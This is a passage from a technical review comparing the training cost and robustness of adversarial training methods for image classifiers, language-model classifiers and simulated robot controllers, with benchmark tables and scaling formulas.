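Later methods changed the starting point again or added a penalty to the loss. N-FGSM draws stronger noise and does not clip the result. FGSM-PGI starts from changes that it stored earlier in training. GradAlign penalises the network when the gradient points in different directions at neighbouring points, and NuAT penalises differences between its outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan and Yao ran all of them on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes:

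| Method | CIFAR-10: minutes | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet: minutes | Tiny-ImageNet: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 117 | 50.5% | 476 | 19.8% |
| Free | 33 | 44.3% | 138 | 13.5% |
| FGSM | 33 | 37.3% | 135 | 14.9% |
| FGSM with random start | 32 | 43.1% | 135 | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM | 32 | 47.8% | 136 | 18.8% |
| FGSM-PGI | 44 | 49.9% | 187 | 19.6% |
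| NuAT | 49 | 50.1% | 255 | 10.2% |
| GradAlign | 94 | 48.0% | 599 | 17.9% |

The best one-step methods score within a point of PGD and take about 40% of its training time. N-FGSM scores one to three points lower than PGD but takes less than 30% of the time, so it is probably the better choice for a team that has to retrain often.

FGSM-PGI needs more memory to achieve its accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet it used 18.6 gigabytes, compared with 4.6 for PGD, because it stores adversarial changes to the training images. At four bytes per value, storing one change for each of 100,000 camera images of 256 by 256 pixels would take about 79 gigabytes.

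### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained with a one-step method can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks while still resisting the attack used in training. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. In ordinary robust overfitting, robust accuracy declines gradually, according to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025).

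During training with a single-step attack, the network's response can become sharply curved near each image. The step then ends at a harmless point, even though more harmful points remain within the budget, and the network is effectively training on clean images.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) reran plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch, around the twentieth of 100. Checkpoints saved 100 batches apart showed clean accuracy rising from 73% to 80% as accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%. An engineer who watched only the training loss and clean accuracy would have thought training was going well. Testing with a weak PGD attack, with three steps of two brightness levels each, would also have missed the collapse, because it still gave a robust accuracy of 86% afterward.

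The running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Pan measured the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness dropped by about three quarters. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to pull the weights back once they start to drift. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different account, in which the network overfits to the attack pattern as it would to the hidden trigger of a backdoor. Both accounts could be right, since Pan describes how the weights move and the backdoor account describes what the network learns.

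### Remedies for the collapse

Random starts, the first widely used remedy, do not always prevent the collapse, although *SORA* (2026) credits them with doing so. In Pan and Yao's three CIFAR-10 runs, the robust accuracy of FGSM with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, which they interpreted as a sign of catastrophic overfitting. The stronger noise of N-FGSM reduced the standard deviation to 0.4 points with no extra computation.

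Other remedies adjust the attack's step size during training or add a penalty, as GradAlign and NuAT do. GradAlign took longer than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, even though it is meant to save time. NuAT matched PGD on CIFAR-10 but reached only half of PGD's robust accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, so engineers cannot assume that a remedy that works on one dataset will work on another.

Pan's own remedy tests the network after each epoch with a ten-step PGD attack on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best so far, the method resets the weights to their running average and training continues. The threshold lies between the largest dip in healthy runs (6.5 points) and the smallest first dip in a collapse (9.6 points). This leaves little room for error. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of ten triggered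 the reset one epoch later and led to 7.9%.

The reset is added to a one-step method that collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without it. Each run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD. If half the runs fail and nobody notices until the end, a usable network takes 2.1 hours on average, which eliminates the saving. With the reset, all four runs succeeded, with an average robust accuracy of 50.5%. Pan notes that four successes are still compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset also can't prevent plain FGSM from collapsing, because the average drifts along with the weights. In one collapsed run, accuracy under attack stayed high on the validation images while the network failed on the test images, so a plant or robot team would still need a separate test with a strong attack.

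### Standard training first

Wang and colleagues trained on clean images for the first part of a 100-epoch schedule and switched to PGD, a multi-step attack, for the rest, on the theory that a network learns to resist attacks faster once it can already recognise objects.

Each epoch without an attack saves 104.6 seconds. Ten of them reduce the total from 12,385 to 11,339 seconds, a saving of 8.45%, and thirty save 25.3%. More generally, if a share *s* of the epochs is standard and the overhead factor is *r*, the saving is

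$$s\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

The saving can never exceed *s*, however much computation the attack takes, and raising *s* too far reduces robustness. Robust accuracy was 40.1% with either zero or thirty standard epochs, but it fell to 39.1% with forty and 35.1% with sixty. Clean accuracy was slightly higher with ten to thirty standard epochs than with none.

Cutting training time by a quarter with no loss is a good result for such a simple change, but the baseline was weak. Full PGD training reached only about 36% accuracy under AutoAttack here, well below the 44% that Pan and Yao measured for plain PGD. A late start might reduce robustness more when the rest of the training is better tuned. It also gave slightly worse results under AutoAttack on two of the three datasets, including a drop from 48.7% to 46.5% on handwritten digits.

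### Attacking only selected images

Another way to save time is to attack fewer images in each batch. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of them and trained on the rest unchanged. Their better selection rule uses the margin, the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A margin near zero means a small change could flip the decision, so the method picks images at random with probability inversely proportional to the size of the margin. It runs ten PGD steps on those images, then updates the weights using the loss on the attacked images plus a weighted loss on the whole clean batch. For the first two epochs, when margins mean little, it gives every image the same chance of being picked.

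On CIFAR-10 this gave 40.3% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 38.0% from attacking every image. Choosing a quarter of the images uniformly at random throughout training gave 30.2%, so the choice of images matters. A second rule, which favoured images whose gradients agreed with the batch average, gave 32.2%, little better than random selection.

Training time fell by 22%, from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, though Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction. Based on the number of passes, the saving should have been about 60%. One likely reason it was smaller is that the ten attack steps still have to run one after another, and a GPU may need almost as long to process a quarter of a small batch as all of it. The accuracy figures also need some caution, because they come from PGD rather than AutoAttack and the tables don't show variation between runs.

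### Interval bound propagation

Certified training trains on an upper bound of the loss instead of searching for an attack. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, layer by layer.

Take two pixels with brightness 120 and 80 and a budget of two steps. The first lies between 118 and 122, the second between 78 and 82. A unit that subtracts the second from the first must then give a result between 36 and 44. For a whole layer with weights W and offsets b, the computer tracks the midpoint μ of each interval and its radius r, which is half its width:

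$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

The bars denote the absolute values of the weights, which are used because the worst case pushes each input in whichever direction does harm. A ReLU unit replaces negative limits with zero. At the last layer, training computes the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still scores highest, no input change within the budget can alter the decision.

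Each layer needs two multiplications where standard training needs one, so a training step takes roughly twice the arithmetic, or three times if the loss also includes the clean image. This is far less arithmetic than a ten-step attack requires, and there are no attack steps to run in sequence.

The limits are loose because they ignore how values depend on one another. Suppose two units both copy the first pixel and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true answer is always zero, but the method treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −4 to 4. This slack grows with each layer. In a layer with 256 inputs and weights of about 1/16, the interval's radius grows 16-fold. A ReLU unit then halves an interval centred on zero, which leaves a factor of about eight per layer. Five such layers widen the intervals more than 30,000 times, and wider or deeper networks widen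 them even more. To get a useful bound, training has to push the weights into a narrow range of settings that keep the intervals small, which leaves the network less freedom to learn its task.

In Jung and Szyller's table, CROWN-IBP reached only 36% clean accuracy, compared with 84% for PGD training, even though it combines intervals with tighter bounds based on straight lines and raises the budget gradually over the first 100 epochs. A robot that misreads almost two thirds of ordinary images is no use, even if its other readings come with a guarantee. Training was not quick either, because the tighter bounds take extra computation and the schedule is long.

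### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee with almost no extra training. The engineer trains an ordinary network on images with random noise added, which took Jung and Szyller eight minutes. In use, the computer makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input can shift the vote only slightly, so a clear majority is safe. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets at least a share *p* of the votes, the answer holds for every change with overall (ℓ2) length below

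$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. Because *p* is an estimate from a sample of votes, the guarantee is statistical and carries a small chance of error.

The 66% robust accuracy in the table is for a radius of 0.25, much smaller than the budget of the other methods. If an attacker changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image equally, this radius allows a change of only 1.15 brightness steps per value. On a camera image of 256 by 256 pixels, it allows about a seventh of a step. Larger images therefore need stronger noise for the same protection per pixel, and the network has to recognise objects in the noisy images.

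Smoothing also moves computation from training to use. Jung and Szyller used 100 noisy copies of each input to choose the class and 10,000 to estimate its share of the vote. Testing took 47 minutes, about six times as long as training. A robot could use fewer copies, but then the guarantee would cover only smaller perturbations.

### From small images to camera images

Most of these timings come from CIFAR-10, whose images measure 32 by 32 pixels. The gesture robot's images have 64 times as many pixels. Tiny-ImageNet, with 64 by 64 images, has twice as many training images as CIFAR-10 and eight times as many pixels in total, but PGD training took only about four times as long. This suggests that the CIFAR-10 runs left part of the GPU idle. On larger images, the measured overhead factor of a multi-step attack may therefore be closer to the count than it was here (6.4 against 14.3), and attacking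 fewer images may save more than 22%. For a plant model that reads a few dozen sensors, fixed overhead could take up even more of each epoch, and the measured factor could be lower.

The accuracy results are harder to extend to larger images. On ImageNet, with images of about 224 by 224 pixels, researchers usually weaken the attack to reduce computation. Jung and Szyller trained TRADES and MART on four GPUs with five PGD steps and half the CIFAR-10 attack budget. Luo and colleagues used two steps. These experiments do not include a ten-step PGD run at that size, so they cannot show whether one-step methods would still come within a percentage point of its accuracy on a robot's camera images.

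## Scaling experiments: robustness against model size, data and compute

Scaling studies keep the training method fixed and vary the size of the network, the amount of data and the total computation, whereas the timed experiments varied the method on a fixed network and dataset. Scaling studies then fit a formula to predict the results of larger runs. For image classifiers, these formulas predict that robust accuracy rises slowly with computation and levels off below 100%.

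### The main experiment

Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using over 10²² arithmetic operations in total. To fit their formulas, they trained eight WideResNets, which are image networks with easily adjustable depth and width, ranging from 6 million to 316 million parameters. Every run used the TRADES loss and a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of eight brightness levels, so each training step took about nine times the computation of an ordinary one.

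CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the researchers set up seven image generators to make more. Each generator produced 30 or 100 million images, and the researchers trained the networks on 5 to 100 million of them. Each network trained on almost every image only once, so a larger dataset added new images rather than more repetition.

The researchers measured the quality of the generators with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that a standard network extracts from generated and real images. A score of zero means that the statistics match. Scores ranged from 1.65 for the best generator to 35.5 for the worst, a diffusion model that took only five steps to turn noise into a picture.

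### The loss formula

With the fitted constants filled in, the formula for the loss on attacked test images is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. Neither affects the third, which depends only on image quality.

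For the largest network, which has 316 million parameters and was trained on 100 million images with an FID of 1.76, the three terms of the loss are 0.061, 0.108 and 0.565. The third term, more than three quarters of the loss, would remain however much the network and dataset grew. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss L to robust accuracy with the linear formula 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives 71% for this network.

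If N and D grow without limit, only the third term remains, which limits robust accuracy to 83% for images with an FID of 1.76. The limit is 90% for perfect images, which is the plateau the paper predicts. For images with an FID of 14.3 it is 70%, less than the best networks already achieve with better images.

The formula predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit, but it fitted poorly when the researchers included the worst generator. A more complicated formula that covers all seven generators has a third term of 0.52 for perfect images, which corresponds to a ceiling of 87%. The plateau therefore depends somewhat on the formula, and no run has come close enough to test it.

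### Dividing computation between the network and the data

An engineer with more computation can train a larger network, use more images, or do both. Bartoldson and colleagues found the best split by picking the run with the lowest loss at each level of computation. The best network size and number of images each grew as a power of the computation, with exponents that depended on image quality.

| | Good images (FID 1.76) | Poor images (FID 35.5) |
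|---|---|---|
| Exponent for network size | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Exponent for number of images | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| With 10 times the computation | 3.6 times larger network, 2.7 times more images | 5.4 times larger network, 1.9 times more images |
| With 100 times the computation | 13 times larger network, 7 times more images | 29 times larger network, 3.5 times more images |

The entries for tenfold computation are 10 raised to each exponent, which gives 10^0.56 = 3.6 and 10^0.43 = 2.7. Their product is close to ten because a run's computation is proportional to the network size times the number of images.

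For good images, the loss formula gives exponents of 0.48 and 0.52, so computation should be split almost equally between a larger network and more images, as researchers have found for ordinary language models and their data. When the images are poor, the network learns less from each additional one, so more of the computation should go into a larger network. Because a larger network also costs more to run, poor synthetic data can make a robot more expensive to operate as well as to train.

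The researchers used these results to choose settings for new runs. The best network had 366 million parameters and trained on a mix of real images and 500 million synthetic ones, 300 million of them distinct. It reached 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% clean accuracy. Training took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations.

An earlier network with 267 million parameters reached 70.7%, but it was too large for the computation spent on it. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.6%.

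### Longer training for a smaller network

A network smaller than the best size for its training computation can also be as robust if it trains on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that halving the network increases training computation by only about 10%, because the smaller network needs about 2.2 times as many images but each takes half as much computation. This trade-off is worthwhile for a robot, because its network runs all the time after being trained once.

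Shrinking a network below the best size increases the training computation it needs. According to the fitted constants, a network a quarter of the best size needs about twice as much as one of the best size. Below about a twentieth of the best size, no number of training images can make up for the missing parameters.

These estimates are probably too optimistic for small networks. The fit excludes networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that trained on more than 10 million good images, because some of them did worse than the formula predicts. Most networks small enough for a robot's onboard computer are in that size range.

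### The limits of more computation

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. 25,000 of the fastest GPUs available in 2024 would need about 3,000 years to perform that many. At the same speed, one GPU would need about 40 days to complete their record run.

A run of 10²⁵ operations would use about 7,000 times as much computation as the record run and take 750 GPU-years. The formula predicts that such a run, using images of FID 1.76, would reach 80% robust accuracy, compared with 73% for the record run. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds less than two percentage points on average.

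The human level in this estimate is also about 90%. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, usually because the attack had hidden the object or made it look like something else. For 39% of these invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

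Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.5% and the human figure is 96.5%. The human results come from only three viewers, all of whom worked on the project, and the close match between the human figure and the predicted plateau could be partly chance. Still, the invalid images show that part of the remaining error comes from the attack budget. If the budget lets an attacker turn a stop gesture into something that people also read as "start", extra computation can't fix the problem.

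### An earlier estimate with less data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion from 320 models, which took more than ten thousand GPU hours to train. They used four WideResNets with 36 to 266 million parameters and varied the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether the data included one million synthetic images. They then took the best robust accuracy at each level of computation and fitted

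$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

Using ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which raises an accuracy of 60% to 61.4%. The exponent is rounded, so the true gain could be from 0.7 to 2.1 points. Electricity costs rose almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95.

This gain is close to what Bartoldson and colleagues' later formula predicts, although the two experiments used their computation differently. Debenedetti and colleagues had at most a million synthetic images, so they could use more computation only on larger networks, more attack steps or more passes through the same images. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, enlarging a network from 36 to 266 million parameters without adding data raises robust accuracy by only about three points. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that accuracy rose faster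 with computation when the training data included synthetic images, so both studies suggest that data was the main bottleneck.

They rebuilt a published training method from its description and code, and reached 59.9% robust accuracy where the original paper reported 63.6%. This shortfall, a risk for anyone budgeting for a hardened model, is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundred times more computation. They did not repeat runs to measure chance variation, because a single long run of a large network took more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs.

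### Benchmark accuracy now

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers hardened against adversarial attacks. The best robust accuracy it lists for CIFAR-10 is 59.5% for models from 2019, 65.9% for 2020, 71.1% for 2023 and 73.7% for 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues' network achieved the 2024 result.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models, the newest from 2024, with that of ordinary networks. The last column below shows the average loss in clean accuracy, counting only hardened models for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of the same architecture.

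| Images and budget per pixel | Best ordinary network, clean accuracy | Most robust network, clean accuracy | Most robust network, robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 99.5% | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 steps | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The CIFAR-10 entry for the most robust network follows RobustBench. Bunzel gives first place to a version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network adjusted after training with MeanSparse, at 75.3% robust accuracy. On RobustBench, Croce and colleagues list that version second, at 73.1%. Their figure may be lower because they accept results from attacks designed for a particular model as well as from AutoAttack. The most robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet also use MeanSparse, so their robust accuracy may be overstated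 too.

On CIFAR-10, scaling has recovered much of the clean accuracy that adversarial training used to lose. The record network reaches 93.7% clean accuracy, only 1.1 points below the ordinary WideResNet that RobustBench lists for comparison, but it has about ten times as many parameters. CIFAR-100 spreads the same number of images over 100 classes, and its most robust network is 21 points behind the best ordinary one. A robot that distinguishes three gestures may therefore lose less accuracy than one that has to recognise a hundred kinds of object.

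Tests on clean images can also miss a loss of accuracy that matters outdoors. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues' ordinary network got 74% right, while three hardened ones got between 22% and 39%. Although adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image damage, a robot team should test the conditions it expects rather than rely on that average.

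Retraining only the last part of a hardened network can improve it with less compute. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) kept the main body of such networks fixed and replaced the final layer with one that compares an image's features with a typical example of each class. This raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. These figures come from Wang's own attack procedure, so they do not belong in the RobustBench ranking. The new layer also derives its typical examples partly from the other images in the same batch, so a robot, which usually classifies one frame at a time, may not get the same benefit.

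### Large models without adversarial training

Some studies report that larger models are more robust even without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used images with changed colours, overlaid geometric patterns, blur and other damage, as well as drawings and other artistic versions of the objects. They measured how often a model failed on the altered version of an image it had classified correctly.

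Models with ten times more training data failed 3.2 percentage points less often, and models with ten times more parameters failed 13.4 points less often. Larger models usually also had more data, so the researchers fitted both effects together. In that fit, ten times more data was associated with a drop of only 0.5 points in the failure rate, and ten times more parameters with a drop of 12.5 points.

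The quality of the training images mattered too. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of altered images after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web did slightly worse.

None of these attacks used a model's gradients to search for its weaknesses, so the results show how well large models handle unusual images. They are weak evidence of how those models would perform against an attacker who has a copy of them. The ordinary WideResNet in RobustBench classifies 94.8% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

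Zimmerli and colleagues also trained three ordinary networks on images overlaid with geometric patterns. The networks handled new shapes and rotations of the patterns but not new colours. A large pretrained model may be a good way to handle bad weather and clutter in a robot's camera images, but it doesn't replace adversarial training if deliberate attacks are a concern.

Increasing size alone does not reliably make language models more robust either. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, most of them adapted into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters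 than against one about fifty times smaller.

### The balance between attack and defence

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against attacks and compared the computation used for attack and for defense. Their main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and uses gradients to replace them one at a time until the classifier makes a mistake. In each round of training, they attacked 200 texts, added the altered versions to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data.

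For each model size, researchers plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation spent on defence, using logarithmic scales. Every line had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation multiplies the computation the attacker needs by only 1.4. An attacker who can increase computation by the same factor as the defender therefore gains an advantage.

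Larger models shifted these lines in the defender's favour. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model would take more computation than defending it, but Howe and colleagues did not observe this at any size they tested. Models trained against attacks that add tokens at the end of a text did not reliably resist tokens added at the beginning, whatever the model's size.

Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation to become equally robust. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the same data to measure how the computation grew for spam classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The computation needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger needed about four times the computation and 38% as many examples.

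Pretraining computation grows in proportion to N for these models, so the defence's computation fell from about 0.3% of pretraining for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The total overhead factor was therefore at most about 1.003, compared with about 9 for Bartoldson and colleagues' image networks. Much of this difference arises because the image networks were trained on attacks from the first step, while the language models were trained on them only after ordinary training and for a limited number of rounds.

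The exponent of 0.60 may be too low. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, with attacks that strengthened more quickly over those 5 rounds. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute for small models. The four smallest models had the same schedule, but the exponent for those models alone could lie anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87. The type of training attack mattered more than the exact exponent, because models of every size trained against random tokens failed to reach the 10% target against the stronger attack.

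An attacker's total computing power matters most when they can prepare in advance. Someone with a copy of a robot's vision network can spend weeks designing a printed patch to fool it. An intruder who must falsify plant readings between two samples has only milliseconds, so the defender may not need to match their total computing power.

### From images to control

These experiments measure single classifications, so they apply most directly to robots' perception models, but the cost grows with image size. A WideResNet applied at full resolution to images of 256 by 256 pixels needs 64 times as many operations per image as on CIFAR-10. A run like the record one would take about 9 × 10²² operations, or seven GPU-years at the speed assumed above. Most networks for large images reduce this cost by shrinking the images in the early layers, but the fitted constants would also change.

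Synthetic data is harder to transfer to robots and industrial plants. Bartoldson and colleagues could make hundreds of millions of useful images because generators already imitate CIFAR-10 very well. A robot team might use a simulator instead, and a plant operator might use a process model. Errors in these models, such as wrong friction or a missing valve fault, would probably limit robustness as poor images do, but FID cannot measure them. An engineer could train on several amounts of simulated data and check whether robustness on real recordings is still improving before generating more.

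Control policies differ more fundamentally because their decisions affect the data they train on, whereas D in the image experiments counts images fixed before training starts. Ten times as many environment steps therefore do not necessarily bring ten times as many new situations.

Robust accuracy weights every wrong label equally, but a controller may recover from one bad decision and crash after ten in a row. Engineers therefore can't use the scaling exponents for images to work out how many environment steps they need to train a hardened controller.

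## Simulated robots: the cost of training a controller against an adversary

A disturbance to a controller also affects its later decisions, so the most damaging attack must be planned over the whole run. An image attack such as PGD, by contrast, searches for the change that does the most harm to a single output.

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, give the example of crossing a deep valley by either a short, narrow bridge, which is better in clear weather, or a longer, wide one, which is safer in fog. A controller has to learn the later consequences of errors to choose the wide bridge. Training it to keep its outputs steady under small changes does not teach it this.

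### The worst disturbance as a learning problem

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, write out the attacker's task for disturbances to a robot's motor commands. The attacker sees the state s and adds a disturbance δ, of at most ε per motor, to the action a that the policy π chooses. The attacker's reward and the chance of reaching the next state s′ are

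$$R_\nu(s,\delta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[R(s,a+\delta)\big],\qquad P_\nu(s'\mid s,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[P(s'\mid s,a+\delta)\big]$$

where R is the robot's own reward and P describes how the robot moves. The attacker thus faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the robot and its policy together form the environment and the goal is to make the robot's total reward as low as possible. Solving it takes trial and error, so an inner attack that looks ahead uses environment steps as well as gradient calculations.

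The experiments mostly use four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: Hopper (one leg, 11 state variables), Walker2d (two legs, 17), HalfCheetah (two legs, 17) and Ant (four legs, usually 111). They earn reward mainly for moving forward. The usual training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), runs the current policy for about 2,000 environment steps, makes several passes over the recorded data to favour actions that turned out better than expected, and then discards it.

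### An adversary that pushes the robot

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, introduced by Pinto and colleagues in 2017, alternates between training the controller and training an adversary policy that pushes the robot. Each policy needs fresh runs on its turn because the other has changed. If both collect equal amounts of data, training takes twice as many environment steps as training the controller alone.

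Nakanishi and colleagues note that the resulting policies are robust in experiments but have no theoretical guarantees. Training against an adversary can also greatly reduce a controller's performance when it is not under attack. Nie and colleagues tested two later methods that train a controller alongside an adversary that alters its actions. On Ant, the better of the two earned a reward of 705 with no attack, compared with 5,548 for standard training with the same kind of algorithm.

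### Smoothing the policy

SA-PPO (state-adversarial PPO) defends against false observations without an adversary policy. It adds a penalty to the PPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{PPO}}+\kappa\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\;\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)\big)$$

Here s is the true state, s̃ is a falsified version of it within the attack budget, D measures how much the policy's output changes, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. TRADES has the same form for image classifiers.

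The policy's output for each motor is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and D is the squared shift in the mean divided by 2σ². Suppose a motor's mean command is 0.4, and bounds on the network's output keep it between 0.1 and 0.6 under any false reading. The largest shift is 0.3, so with σ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.3² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.18. Interval bounds or tighter methods can provide these limits during training, or a gradient search can look for the worst reading instead.

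SA-PPO needs no extra environment steps. It also has some theoretical support, because the reward lost to the worst attack is at most a constant times the largest change in the policy's output at any state. However, its penalty on these changes treats all states alike and ignores where a wrong action leads.

### An adversary that falsifies observations

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) applies the turn-taking scheme to observations. The adversary policy reads the true state and outputs a false one within the allowed perturbation. The controller acts on the false state, and the adversary receives the negative of the controller's reward. At every step, the adversary has to choose one number for each of the robot's state variables, which is 111 numbers for Ant.

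PA-ATLA makes this problem smaller. Its adversary picks a target action for the robot, which is 8 numbers for Ant, and a one-step FGSM attack then finds a false observation that pushes the controller towards that action. The adversary has less to learn, but the computer has to calculate an attack gradient at every environment step.

### Estimating the worst case from ordinary runs

WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) drops the adversary policy but still looks ahead. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, train a second critic for this purpose. A critic is a network that predicts the total future reward after an action. The usual one assumes that the policy will carry out its intended actions, while the extra one assumes an attack at every later step:

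$$\underline{Q}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

The set 𝒜_adv(s′) contains every action that a false observation could cause in the next state s′, and γ is a discount slightly below 1 for later rewards. Training goes as follows:

1. Run the robot without any attack and record the states, actions and rewards.
2. For each next state, compute bounds on the actions that an attack could cause.
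3. Search that range for the action with the lowest predicted worst-case reward, using 50 gradient steps.
4. Train the extra critic on the recorded reward plus the discounted value of that action.
5. Update the policy to raise both the ordinary and the worst-case predictions. Add the SA-PPO penalty, with more weight in states where a wrong action would cost more.

Suppose the robot earns 3 points now and would earn 200 later if it acted as intended, but only 150 after the worst action an attack could cause. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary critic learns 3 + 0.99 × 200 = 201, and the extra critic learns 3 + 0.99 × 150 = 151.5. Over many updates, low values spread back from dangerous states to the decisions that lead there, so the policy can learn to avoid the narrow bridge.

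WocaR needs fewer environment steps because it models the attack only in the critic's calculations. However, the critic must estimate the value of actions that the robot may never have tried in those states, and these estimates may be poor. The bounds can also include actions that no permitted attack could cause, which makes the policy too cautious.

### Training times on Hopper and Ant

Liang and colleagues timed five methods on one type of older consumer GPU. One of them, RADIAL, trains on an upper bound of the PPO loss and is similar to certified training. The last column shows the lowest average reward under five kinds of attack, with a budget of 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for Ant.

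| Robot | Method | Hours | Environment steps (millions) | Reward without attack | Lowest reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Standard PPO | not given | 2.0 | 3,167 | 160 |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3,705 | 856 |
| Hopper | ATLA | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3,291 | 1,232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3,449 | 1,529 |
| Hopper | RADIAL | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3,740 | 1,439 |
| Hopper | WocaR | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3,616 | 2,390 |
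| Ant | Standard PPO | not given | 10.0 | 5,687 | −2,580 |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 8.9 | 10.0 | 4,292 | −1,296 |
| Ant | ATLA | 12.8 | 10.0 | 5,359 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 12.3 | 10.0 | 5,469 | 2,986 |
| Ant | RADIAL | 10.2 | 10.0 | 5,076 | 1,544 |
| Ant | WocaR | 8.7 | 7.5 | 5,596 | 3,164 |

WocaR was the fastest method on both robots and had the highest reward under attack. ATLA took 2.4 times as long on Hopper and 1.5 times as long on Ant.

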